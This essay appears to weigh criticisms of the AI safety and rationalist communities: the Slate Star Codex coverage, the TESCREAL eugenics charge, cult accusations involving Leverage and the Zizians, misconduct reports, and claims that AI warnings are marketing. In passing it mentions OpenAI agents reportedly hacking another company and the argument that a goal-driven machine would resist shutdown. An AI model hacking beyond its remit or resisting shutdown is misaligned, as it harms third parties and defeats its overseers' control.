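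Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of the gossip site Gawker who had read and liked Slate Star Codex, defended the reporting in *My New Band Is*. She conceded that a fairly short article had oversimplified the blog, but thought it conveyed why people found the site compelling. In her view, people who disliked the article missed this and focused on a criticism that had been there from the beginning, that debates about free speech often neglect who has the power to speak freely. She saw the same blind spot in Alexander's rebuttal, where he wrote that women are scarce in technology because they lose interest by high school. Spiers answered that other people discourage girls and punish them more for failing, which matters in a subject that people learn by failing. Her answer addresses what Alexander had said and would have made a good paragraph in the original article.

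Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) agreed with Metz that the far right's friends among technology magnates were a serious story, but called his attempt to put Slate Star Codex at its centre "wild and tenuous". Noah Smith, in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, objected that Metz's article reinforced a mistaken stereotype of the whole industry as right-wing.

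Metz told Davis that what he had written was true, that he had far more reporting than he could fit in, and that Alexander and his readers were always "dancing around those areas". He may have been right about the dancing. A few days after the article appeared, a former acquaintance, Topher Brennan, published an email that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. Its author thought that "human biodiversity", a euphemism for the claim that races differ genetically in abilities and behaviour, was probably partly correct. If the email is genuine, the conclusion that many readers drew from the Murray passage was closer to the truth than Alexander's rebuttal suggests. But Metz had given those readers a post about truckers as evidence. If he had good grounds for thinking that Alexander held this view, he should have said so and presented them, so that Alexander could answer.

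The article's larger suggestion, that the blog was a gateway to the far right, could have been checked. Metz reported that Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the rationalists, felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair. Piper told Davis that she had instead said she disliked articles that set one opinion against another, and had suggested that Metz find out who was right by looking at the blog's annual reader survey or at traffic to right-wing sites. That would have tested the premise that an argument from association needs. The same figures might also have helped to test Aaronson's belief that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Trump.

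### Was it malicious?

Alexander believed that the newspaper was retaliating. People "in the know" had warned him that it would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse, to punish him for embarrassing it. The timing fits, since the questions became much less friendly after he deleted the blog. But deleting the blog to keep his name out of an article would also have made any competent reporter wonder what he was hiding. Only weeks before the article appeared, Alexander himself wrote that his contacts in journalism did not think the change was necessarily sinister.

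Spiers thought the retaliation theory seemed plausible only to people inside a small bubble. Most people at *The New York Times* had never heard of the blog, she wrote, and the reporter was probably working on six other stories. *The Framers and the Framed* agrees with her and offers a more ordinary explanation. Reporters have to simplify, so they start with a frame, and a reporter who expects an internet subculture to be full of bigots will notice the ones it has. The essay also quotes a former editor at the newspaper who said that its reporters often had to fit their stories to a narrative that editors had chosen in advance.

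This seems the most likely explanation, although it isn't much comfort to the people in the article. *The Framers and the Framed* compares the reporter to a Greek god who comes down for an afternoon and leaves the mortals with scars. It also cites Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* article of July 2020 as evidence that these people could accept criticism from someone who had done the research. That article criticised them too, but provoked far less anger.

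That essay is unsympathetic to AI safety. A footnote calls the rationalists' appeals for money to prevent an AI catastrophe a grift, and questions how Metz could have left them out. The omission is strange, given how much of the community's effort went into AI.

### What social overlap can show

The economist Glen Weyl, one of the rationalists' fiercest critics, came to doubt his own use of association. He had spent months attacking them as the purest example of what was wrong with Silicon Valley. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) withdrew the attacks, though he still disliked most of what the rationalists wrote and thought many of the arguments against them were reasonable. He decided that he had been wrong to treat them as representative of Silicon Valley, where most people are much less ideological and more interested in getting rich.

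Weyl thought the social ties between the rationalists and the neoreactionaries were obvious, and that defenders who denied them were not believable. But he compared the two groups to competitors in a niche sport, who see a lot of each other because they want the same prize. Both groups wanted the loyalty of young people in technology, and rationalists might spend time around neoreactionaries because they feared losing that audience to them. If he is right, the dinners, links and long email exchanges would happen whether or not the groups agreed, so they are poor evidence of agreement. Money, hiring and public endorsement are better evidence, since people rarely give them to rivals.

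### TESCREAL and the eugenics charge

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the fullest argument from ancestry in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that seven ideologies form a single bundle, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They claim that this bundle supplies much of the motive for building AGI, that it descends from the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, and that it retains the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people.

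Gebru and Torres begin their family tree with Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the name of this idea. Next comes the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1957 he popularised the word "transhumanism" for the hope that humanity could transcend its limits. Gebru and Torres call transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, which uses genetic engineering and other technology where the first wave relied on breeding.

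In the late 1980s the Extropians, a group of mostly libertarian transhumanists in California, took up similar hopes. They later started an email list, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted. Singularitarians expected machines cleverer than people to transform the world, and cosmists wanted to spread intelligence through the universe. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found an institute to bring about superhuman AI. He later concluded that such AI would probably kill everyone, and he went on to start LessWrong. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his papers on existential risk helped give rise to longtermism. The AI companies came last in this lineage, and several of them drew ideas, money or staff from these circles.

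The later part of this history is largely right, because the same people appear at each stage. The link from Huxley to the Extropians is weaker, because they may have learned little from him directly, though they shared a word and a hope with him.

There is also textual evidence. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity will decline because less gifted people have more children, which was a common fear among the old eugenicists. But he added that evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman studied how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. Torres has often quoted the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in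 a poor country, other things being equal, because richer people innovate more and have more effect on the future.

Critics of the paper object that the ideologies it bundles together have too little in common. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building AGI, while other people in the bundle are racing to build it, so it is odd to attribute both aims to one ideology. Gebru and Torres would answer that the two sides share a picture of the future, in which superhuman machines bring either utopia or extinction, and disagree only about how to reach the utopia. Yudkowsky and Bostrom do share that picture, but it fits a student who gives a tenth of her income to buy mosquito nets much less well. The paper also plays down one source of effective altruism, Peter Singer's essay on famine, although disability activists have accused Singer of eugenics too, over his views on severely disabled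 newborns.

Some people also came to fear AI without passing through any of these movements. Davis raised this when he interviewed Metz again in August 2025, saying that Geoffrey Hinton put the danger above 50 per cent and had clearly not got the idea from the rationalists. Metz replied that many equally well-trained people disagree with Hinton. Their disagreement is a good reason to doubt Hinton's number, but it has nothing to do with where he got it.

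Even a complete account of where the ideas came from wouldn't show whether they are true. Galton developed the concept of correlation while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. Anyone who uses statistics to show that hiring software discriminates against Black applicants is using the eugenicists' tools against their beliefs. This is possible because a correlation coefficient doesn't depend on any view about who should have children, and neither does the argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off.

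### Values that may have survived

Defenders of the paper can reply that this misses the point. Gebru and Torres are asking who should have power over a technology that will affect everybody, so it matters whether people who talk about "humanity" secretly rank some humans above others. History can suggest where to look for such attitudes, but to find out whether they persist, we have to look at what people in the movement have said recently and how others in it reacted.

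The most notorious example came out in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. He had written that Black people are "more stupid" than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and quoted a racial slur to show how others would hear it. In his apology, Bostrom repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive. He declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, leaving that question to people who knew more about the subject.

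The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "reprehensible" and said that all people count equally. On the movement's online forum, some members found his apology evasive and said that incidents like this drove Black people away. Others defended him for refusing to claim a certainty he didn't have. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

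A similar argument broke out in June 2024, after *The Guardian* reported that a forecasting conference in Berkeley had included several speakers with links to eugenics or to claims about race and intelligence. The venue belonged to the organisation that runs LessWrong. Some attendees were disturbed by what they heard, while the organisers defended inviting people with controversial opinions if they had interesting things to say.

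Together with the email that Brennan published, these episodes are decent evidence that an interest in genetic explanations of racial inequality has survived in part of this world, and that some well-regarded members tolerate it. They don't show how common it is. The public condemnations also count against a shared creed, though an organisation that depends on donors would probably have condemned Bostrom's email whatever its staff thought in private. The charge is strongest against arguments like Beckstead's, which value some lives above others, though he did so because of their effects on the future and not because of race.

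Gebru and Torres also make an argument against AGI that doesn't depend on the history of the ideas behind it. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for and in what conditions it has to work. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify a full test, and Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky, whom their paper describes as one of the bundle's central figures, also thinks that nobody knows how to make AGI safe and that nobody should be building it.

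## The charge that the movement is a cult or a religion

People who call the AI safety community a cult may mean that its beliefs look like a religion's, including a prophecy about the end of the world. Or they may mean that its groups control their members, as former Scientologists say their church controlled them. Either claim could be true without the other. Many churches that expect a last judgement let people come and go freely, and a sales company can take over its employees' lives without any prophecy.

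Hostile coverage often merges the two claims, and a 2026 White House memo also used the word "cult". A Dossier article on effective altruism calls the movement a "secular cult" with a "priesthood", its forecasts "apocalyptic prophecies" and the podcaster Liron Shapira a "doomsday preacher". Most of its evidence concerns opinions, such as Peter Singer's views on newborns and some effective altruists' views on shrimp welfare, and hardly any concerns control over members. The article does accuse Shapira of "taqiyya", an Islamic term for hiding one's faith from persecutors, because he registered as a Republican to make worry about AI bipartisan. But Shapira had announced both the registration and his reason for it.

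### The resemblance to religion

Scholars compared ideas about AI to religion before most journalists did. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books about robotics and AI had carried over a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world ends and the faithful get perfect new bodies in a better one. Warnings about AI also fit the pattern. A superintelligent machine takes the place of God, extinction replaces damnation, and a few people who understand the danger might save everyone else.

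Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people from the community's troubled groups, writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025) that Yudkowsky's early essays implicitly promise readers a place in the small elite that will shape humanity's future. In Bloomberg's March 2023 report on the Bay Area scene, the former rationalist Qiaochu Yuan described an unspoken sense of being chosen. He had dropped out of a mathematics doctorate and drifted away from friends who weren't working to prevent the end of the world.

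A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be right. In 2003 the novelist Michael Crichton told an audience in San Francisco that environmentalism was a religion, with an Eden, a fall and a judgement day. He had a point about the resemblance, but carbon dioxide traps heat regardless. The failure of every earlier prophecy of the end of the world is also weaker evidence against new forecasts than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

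A better version of the argument is that stories about the end of the world have attracted followers for thousands of years, so a new one will probably win more believers than its evidence deserves. This is a good reason not to be impressed by how many people fear AI or how strongly they feel, but it doesn't help anyone assess their arguments.

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a cult and asked what would prove the believers wrong. The question is fair, since nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting for it. But the theory also implies that, before then, increasingly capable systems will sometimes pursue their goals in ways their makers had tried to rule out. Many years of very capable agents reliably staying within bounds would count against it. The OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July 2026 count a little in its favour. A doomer who would have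 treated either result as confirmation deserves the comparison with religion. Yudkowsky, at least, has already reversed his central belief once, when he gave up trying to build superhuman AI.

### What makes a group a cult

Most sociologists avoid the word "cult" because it condemns a group before anyone has studied it. They usually write about new religious movements, or about high-control groups, which need not be religious. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied Chinese "thought reform" in the 1950s, and his list of its features begins with control over whom people talk to and what they hear. He later added a leader whom members come to worship and who exploits them. In 1974 the sociologist Lewis Coser described "greedy institutions", which demand a person's undivided loyalty without physically confining them. Three practical questions follow from this literature: whether the group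 cuts members off from other people, whether they can contradict its leader, and what they lose if they leave.

Articles tend to lump together groups that differ a good deal in how well the charge fits them. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have done no harm.

### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011 to learn how people's minds work and use that knowledge to improve the world. Lydia Laurenson reports in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn gave him his first $100,000, that Peter Thiel gave hundreds of thousands more, and that in 2013 his team created the first EA Global conference and held it in their own home. They later moved to a four-storey building in Oakland, where they lived together and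 practised psychological techniques on one another. Recruiters warned candidates that side effects included shaking, severe depression and paranoia. James Dama, a scientist who moved there in 2017, sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls and learned that this was normal.

Some of the researchers came to believe that harmful mental processes could pass between people, and called them "demons", at first as a metaphor. Anders broke up most of the organisation in 2019. Two years later a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, wrote that she had prayed for hours most nights for months to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues, and that she had many symptoms on a list of after-effects of cults. Anders publicly apologised to her. Another former employee, who goes by Cathleen, replied that anyone who explores psychology deeply will probably come across very strange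 things. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, remembers the early years as idyllic.

Laurenson isn't a neutral witness. She discloses that Dama is a close friend and that she received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also funded Leverage. *New York* magazine had commissioned the article, but she withdrew it and published it herself. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris takes this as a sign that Laurenson could not be objective about the group. Laurenson says that professional fact-checkers checked the piece. Much of what she reports is unflattering to Leverage, which makes those parts easier to believe.

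Leverage fits the criterion of isolation well. Its researchers could get their work, housing, meals, therapy, friends and partners from a single organisation, and Brennan reports that some were helpless after they left. It fits the criterion of an unquestionable leader less well, because the people Brennan spoke to said that no one person was to blame. The worst harm happened inside small research teams whose members hurt one another. A team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, unlike teams that spent up to ten hours at a time taking apart each other's thoughts. Each team kept its research secret from the others, so the healthier ones could not intervene.

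By then many rationalists distrusted Leverage, and that distrust may have made things worse. Its staff had to defend their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with people who could have told them it was unusual to argue about demons for ten hours.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival with a philosophy based on a role-playing game, fits the criterion of a dominant leader much better. Its leader, Brent Dill, would respond to a follower's objection to his conduct by asking several others what they thought and sending whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. Two former partners publicly accused Dill of abuse in 2018. Bloomberg reported that a committee at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had looked into earlier complaints and largely cleared him, praising his value to the community. His reputation had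 protected him until an outcry led the centre to apologise, ban him and disband the committee.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are named after Ziz, the pen name of Jack LaSota, a transgender woman whom the authorities call their apparent leader. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* links them to six deaths. In 2022 a member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and later that year somebody killed the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 somebody killed the landlord, and three days later a shootout in Vermont killed group member Felix Bauckholt and border agent David Maland. Other outlets give different totals, and Ngo counts eight in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*.

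"Linked to" can suggest more than prosecutors have alleged about a particular person. LaSota denies a federal gun charge. Prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). Ramer reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that prosecutors have charged Zajko with killing her parents and do not think she acted alone. Teresa Youngblut, who survived the Vermont shootout, has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers say there are reasons to doubt police accounts of the shootout (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). Her case had still not gone to trial in late September 2026, when it had its first hearing in more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

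The Zizians came out of the rationalist community and then turned against it. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest that blocked access to a Center for Applied Rationality retreat. But the group never separated completely from the community. The journalist Max Read quotes Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, who recognised Bauckholt as someone who had been "involved with rationalist discourse" and was "somewhat of a Ziz fan". Ian Leslie, a British writer, thinks most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, but agrees with Brennan that the case is not entirely an anomaly.

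The group also fits poorly with the usual picture of a cult, in which a leader breaks people down until they obey. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the landlord, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Brennan attributes the violence mainly to belief in an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice), according to which a person should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for this theory coherently for years before anyone fought the police. But they tended to cut themselves off from old friends, which probably made the theory harder to doubt. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because it has no former members to ask.

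Ngo describes the Zizians' ideology as a mixture that includes "AI doomerism" and effective altruism. That may be an accurate list of what members believed. Believing that AI could kill everyone does not give anyone a reason to stab a landlord, though fear of AI may have contributed indirectly. Someone familiar with the group told Brennan that its members lived in a story that gave every action great meaning, so a gunfight and an argument about the dishes could seem equally important. Other interviewees worried about consequentialism, the view that only results matter, because almost any harm looks small beside the end of the world. Their worry is a good argument for having some rules that no emergency can override, as Brennan recommends, the most obvious being a rule against murder.

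### The reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to EA had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents from the time. Several women called the movement "cult-like". One said that an influential man who steered students towards sought-after jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, expected her to stay at his home and made a sexual remark to her there. The man soon identified himself publicly, apologised and resigned from the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

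Other accounts remained in dispute. At a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists, two women made allegations against a man who helped run it. He denied them and said one of the women was using them to keep control of the house. The women recalled that a mediator, Aurora Quinn-Elmore, had cast doubt on the accuser and discouraged her from going to the police. Quinn-Elmore told *TIME* that such accounts misrepresented her words and that she believed the women, but admitted she had not handled everything perfectly.

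Residents of the house also tried to work out the odds. One wrote that if between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, the chance of living with someone who has "done something horrible" is between 27 and 96 per cent. The arithmetic is right for a house of 31 people picked at random (1 − 0.99³¹ is about 0.27, and 1 − 0.9³¹ is about 0.96). But the calculation, odd as it looks in a magazine article, shows a real failure of reasoning, because it ignores the accusations when the residents needed to know whether one particular man had done what he was accused of.

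It is much harder to say whether misconduct is more common in EA than elsewhere. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told *TIME* that she had received roughly 20 a year for seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and others about much worse. She said that a movement without a list of members cannot compare its rate with anyone else's. The sex ratio would raise the risk for women even if the men behaved no worse than average. A group that is 70 per cent male has 2.3 men for every woman, so it would have 2.3 times as many offenders per woman as a group with equal numbers.

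Bloomberg's report, a month later, described similar experiences among the rationalists. A man introduced one woman to another man as "perfect ratbait", with "rat" short for rationalist. When she asked about rumours of misconduct by leading men, people told her that the men's flaws were minor compared with the danger of an AI apocalypse. This is probably the most damaging claim in either report, because it links the belief about AI to an excuse for abuse. The belief could do harm in this way even if it were true, since a real danger of extinction would not be a reason to tolerate an abuser.

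The community's reactions varied. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, one of the women in *TIME*, had already written about the problem on EA's online forum, where one commenter said her post would "pollute the epistemic environment". Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), by a journalist who belongs to the community, called the stories horrifying and asked what had to change. Another insider's essay, *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem*, complained that people call themselves "EA-adjacent" to get the movement's benefits without taking responsibility for it.

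### The stock details of the profile

Magazine profiles of the community repeat the same few details, especially group houses, polyamory (having several partners with everyone's consent), Harry Potter fan fiction and a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. All of these exist, but mentioning one is useful only if it supports a claim in the article rather than just making the people seem strange.

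The Dossier mentions that Dario Amodei once lived with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Shared houses are common wherever young people can't afford the rent, but this one is worth reporting because Karnofsky's grant-maker, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, while Amodei worked there and the two men shared the house. Open Philanthropy disclosed the arrangement itself when it announced the grant.

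Nobody has good figures for how many effective altruists are polyamorous, though a former EA data scientist guessed about 30 per cent. Plenty of people, including many women, choose polyamory happily. It becomes relevant when a man who invites a student to join his relationships also has influence over her career, as some women described to *TIME*. The same would be true of a married professor who wanted an affair with a student.

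The fan fiction is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel in which Yudkowsky rewrote Harry as a young scientist. It helps explain how people join, though articles often mention it for a laugh. Crotteau found the rationalists through it. Brennan thinks its hero, who defies an uncaring world alone, encouraged some readers to expect a grand role, when preventing a catastrophe mostly involves paperwork.

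Roko's basilisk began in 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The threat was supposed to frighten people into helping now. Yudkowsky angrily deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. Writers like the idea because it resembles hell and because it sounds as if rationalists live in fear of it, although very few seem to have taken it seriously. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed it would work and had objected to someone spreading an idea they thought was dangerous. The deletion is more informative than the idea because it shows one man deciding what a community could discuss on its main website.

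### Can people disagree, and can they leave?

Defenders reply that the community constantly argues with itself in public, which cults don't do. They add that it has no single leader and that anyone can leave by no longer visiting its websites. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky has stayed out of efforts to build the community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation.

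These replies are convincing about the movement as a whole, but less so about some of its smaller circles, because people can hold power without a formal title. Jo Freeman, a feminist activist, described the problem in the early 1970s in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*. She had seen women's groups refuse to have leaders and end up run by cliques of friends whom nobody had elected or could remove. Anders also preferred not to impose structure on Leverage, and roles there became so confusing that he put up colour-coded photographs of the staff to show who was connected to whom. Wise points out that EA has no official leadership and no formal process for complaints. This can be a defence of the movement, but it also means that a woman with a complaint may not know who has the authority to act on it.

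The fact that people can leave EA is weak evidence that it isn't a cult, because people also left the Unification Church when it was one of the most feared cults in Britain. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended the church's workshops. About nine in ten never joined, and most of those who did had left within two years. How much a person would lose by leaving matters more, and it varies widely. A teacher in Leeds who donates part of her salary can stop tomorrow and lose nothing, but someone in Berkeley whose job, room, friends and partner all come from the same few hundred people would have to replace most of his life. Many of the women who spoke to *TIME* asked for anonymity because so few people and organisations controlled the best jobs.

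Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups inside and outside the community, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned there, which gave him a skill he could sell anywhere else, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

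One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since abuse and even murder attract more attention when they come with a philosophy. That could be right, but nobody has compared the number of such groups with the number among, say, yoga teachers or start-up founders of the same age in the same city. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether half a dozen groups is a high number or a low one.

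## The charge that warnings are advertising or a bid to shut out competitors

Many critics think the warnings about AI are simply good for business. Critics of the technology industry tend to argue that talk of the end of the world is advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Investors in start-ups tend to argue that large AI companies want to frighten governments into passing rules that small rivals cannot afford.

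### The advertising argument

The advertising argument grew out of a February 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. He complained about "criti-hype", his word for criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's exaggerated claims. One example was writers who accused Facebook of controlling its users' minds. Facebook sells advertising, so the accusation made its product sound more effective. Vinsel said such critics gave the company free publicity, not that they were lying or taking money. Vice later applied his idea to fears that AI will kill everyone. Pixel Envy's *A Guide For Tech Journalism* recommended the essay alongside advice from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who told reporters to beware of overconfident critics as well as boastful inventors.

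The columnist Brian Merchant turned the complaint into a claim about motive. His column, the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), came out in the week of the open letter that called for a pause. He asked why Sam Altman would keep telling the public that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology he was selling. Merchant's answer goes roughly like this:

1. People who hear that a product could wreck the world conclude that it is extremely powerful.
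2. People who think it is that powerful want to try it, and businesses fear being the only ones without it.
3. The sellers know this, and it is why they issue the warnings.

Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, notes that Merchant had spent years on the history of automation and was about to publish a book on the Luddites. Merchant borrowed the point about businesses from the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated their factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared their competitors would. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* shortened Merchant's argument to a slogan, "The paranoia is the marketing." Three years later, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode added a newer incentive, writing that AI companies have promised far more revenue than they earn, which gives them a strong reason to exaggerate before they sell shares to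 the public.

Merchant's best evidence was a study of jobs that OpenAI had just published with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. It found that about 19 per cent of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to systems like ChatGPT. A salesman could show that figure to any manager who wanted to cut his wage bill. Extinction is a much stranger sales pitch, because the manager would die too. A company that wants to look powerful can say that its product is powerful, as drug companies do, without suggesting that it might kill everybody.

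The column also included a clear case of criti-hype. Senator Chris Murphy, trying to warn people about the technology, exaggerated its abilities by wrongly claiming that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry".

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, makes the argument at book length. It opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would end in catastrophe. The answers ran from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy presented as mathematics, and say the numbers make the people who build AI appear "powerful—if not godlike". They allow that some sellers believe their own marketing. They are right that nobody has good data behind a p(doom), and the range of answers suggests that the people in the room had no common method.

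Prospect made a similar argument in an October 2026 essay and called the result "narrative capture". It says the industry spent years promoting a myth of very clever men whose machines nobody else can understand, until the industry came to believe it too. On this view, boosters and doomers look much alike, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Bender complains in the same essay that reporters marvel at whatever insiders tell them and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

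Merchant's version of the charge fails if the people giving the warnings believe them. Vinsel's version, which is largely the same as the one in Prospect's essay, holds if the claims about AI's power are exaggerated, even if the people making them are sincere.

### Did the warnings come first, and who profits?

Fear of AI is much older than the companies that now sell AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we cannot interrupt, and Marc Andreessen's essay against the doomers links to an article about him as the original doomer. New Lines Magazine, which treats hype and panic about AI as two sides of the same coin, mentions Roko's basilisk, which frightened some LessWrong users five years before OpenAI was founded. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.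 He had no AI to sell at the time, though he may already have been thinking about starting a company.

Nobody invented the fear of AI to sell chatbots, but a company can still keep an old fear in circulation because it has become useful. Dario Amodei often describes future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the phrase in a 2024 essay about curing diseases and ending poverty. Quartz counted it 12 times in his January 2026 essay about AI's dangers, and said that essay also read as a "positioning statement". The phrase describes both a threat and a product, so Amodei may be able to warn about AI and promote it at the same time.

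Many of the people who warn about AI have nothing to gain from making it look powerful. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut the industry down, and Geoffrey Hinton left a job at Google to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 had over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). In it, he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years training models, of acting irresponsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Coxon expected the charge of advertising and wrote in the post, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted by MacInnes in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*).

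The Daily Wire nevertheless called the affair "an op". Its account begins with an exclusive that *The Wall Street Journal* published that evening about the resignation. Somebody evidently planned the publicity, but anyone who thought the public was in danger would do the same. The article is more careful than its opening suggests, since it also says people should take the concerns seriously even if the motives behind them are bad.

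The best argument that the warnings are insincere is based on the conduct of the people who give them. Merchant wrote that a company with real fears about its product would not attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use. Eye magazine quotes a passage in which Bender and Hanna say they would expect people who care about humanity's future to work on cutting carbon emissions, but these people are building ever larger models that use more energy. Andreessen, who agrees with them about little else, also says to watch what these people do and ignore what they say. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin".

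The companies reply that they are in a race, and that if one stops, a less careful rival will take its place. A fisherman can likewise sincerely want a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing until there is one. The companies' argument is coherent but also very convenient, because any company can make it without giving anything up. Better evidence of sincerity would be a sacrifice that a company only pretending to be afraid would not make.

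### Baptists and bootleggers

The argument about competitors comes from economics. In 1983 Bruce Yandle pointed out that two groups in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers wanted Sundays to themselves. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, moved the story to Prohibition and applied it to AI. He took the people who sincerely fear AI for the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies for the bootleggers. A month later he repeated the comparison on a podcast that his own investment firm sponsors, as Fortune (2023) reported. As an argument it has these steps:

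1. Safety rules cost money, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. A large company can therefore gain more from losing its small competitors than it spends on obeying the rules.
3. Large AI companies know this, so they ask for strict rules and use the fear of catastrophe to get them.

Economists have good reason to take the point about cost seriously. Suppose that obeying a law costs every company $10 million a year, whatever its size. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Regulatory capture often works this way, without anyone bribing an official.

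Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left the biggest ones bigger. He admits that the Baptists may be sincere and even right, and that questioning their motives does not answer their arguments. But he also writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the idea to cover almost anyone, since a bootlegger profits when the law passes and a professor gets her salary either way. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of its links on this point to a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. He called Andreessen's description of it "a plain old lie". Andreessen's firm also invests in AI start-ups, so by his own test he has a financial stake in the debate.

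Critics on the left think the companies want weak rules. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argues that belief in superintelligence leads governments towards rules that suit the industry, and that Altman promoted the belief for that reason. Scientific American published a similar complaint about the "toothless voluntary commitments" that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023.

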